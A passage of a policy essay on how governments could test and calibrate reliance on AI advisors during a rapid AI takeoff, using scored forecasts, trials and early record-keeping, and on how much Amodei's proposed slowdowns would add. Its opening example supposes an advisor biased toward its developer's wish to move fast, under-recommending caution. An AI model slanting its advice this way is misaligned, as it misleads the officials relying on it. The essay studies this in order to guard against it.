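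The minister may need less trust in an advisor to act on its warnings than to accept its reassurances, though. Suppose an advisor leans towards its developer's interest in moving fast, so that it recommends slowing down 50% of the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time when it isn't. If the minister starts from even odds, a recommendation to slow down raises her estimate that the danger is real to 83%, while a recommendation to carry on raises her confidence in safety to only 64%. If the slowdown is easy to reverse, she can justify it with an estimate below 83%.

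This depends on knowing which way the advisor leans. A developer might gain from rules that hold back its competitors, and Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture because it supports regulation. Slowing down isn't always easy to reverse either. Shulman worries that it could use up the chance of a later pause.

### Starting the records now

A government can begin collecting evidence before a takeoff, however long the takeoff lasts. Forethought suggests gathering many human judgements about what wise decisions look like, and recording the internal discussions of researchers whose work AI might later take over. Both are worth starting now because they run at human speed, and abundant AI labour may not make them much faster later. Forethought also suggests designing ways for AI systems to improve by training against themselves, if there is good reason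 to think the result would track the truth. That could scale up very quickly, but it requires showing that errors in the early systems shrink instead of growing.

A head start has the same effect in the formula as extra months of takeoff. Three years of records before a two-year takeoff would give the minister 20 scored policy calls instead of none. Twenty calls are far too few to tell 70% accuracy from 60%, but enough to expose a terrible advisor or procedure. The extra work is mostly clerical, since officials already make the calls and would only need to write down dated predictions, the options they rejected and what would count as success. Finnveden's point about agreeing on methods before anyone knows the conclusions is another reason to start early.

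The weakness of early records is that they describe the world before takeoff, and such evidence goes out of date fastest as change accelerates. Slowing the takeoff would add results from the takeoff period, which is the one that matters.

### What an extra year would buy

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He wants the time mainly for making AI systems safe and for public debate. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them, but he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. The extra time would also help a government test its AI advisors.

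| Evidence | Six-month takeoff plus one year | Two-year takeoff plus one year | Two-year takeoff plus two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts one month ahead | 1,700 | 3,500 | 4,700 |
| Predictions of trial results | 85 | 175 | 235 |
| Randomised trials of the advisor | 9 | 27 | 39 |
| Forecasts one year ahead | 600 | 2,400 | 3,600 |
| Long-run effects estimated from early results | 0 | 18 | 30 |
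| Major policy calls | 0 | 0 | 10 |

An extra year helps most in a six-month takeoff, where it allows a useful number of year-ahead forecasts and trials of the advisor when there would otherwise be none. In a two-year takeoff, an extra year triples the number of long-run estimates. Evidence about major policy decisions barely improves, so a delay of a year or two would mostly strengthen the evidence for graduated reliance on the advisor for smaller decisions.

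The delays companies have adopted are much shorter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable but called for legal speed limits. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, while Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, enough time for about 150 more short forecasts.

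Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait wholly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, stretching a six-month takeoff to just under nine months, still too short to finish a nine-month trial. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to what Amodei asked for in September.

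Even those figures depend on all other progress stopping during each wait. Anthropic can keep using its older models for research, and other companies may not wait. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown, but that President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

Even if a government gets an extra year, a nine-month trial would have to start within the first three months to finish in time. Officials would therefore need to choose the offices, measures and advisors before the year begins.
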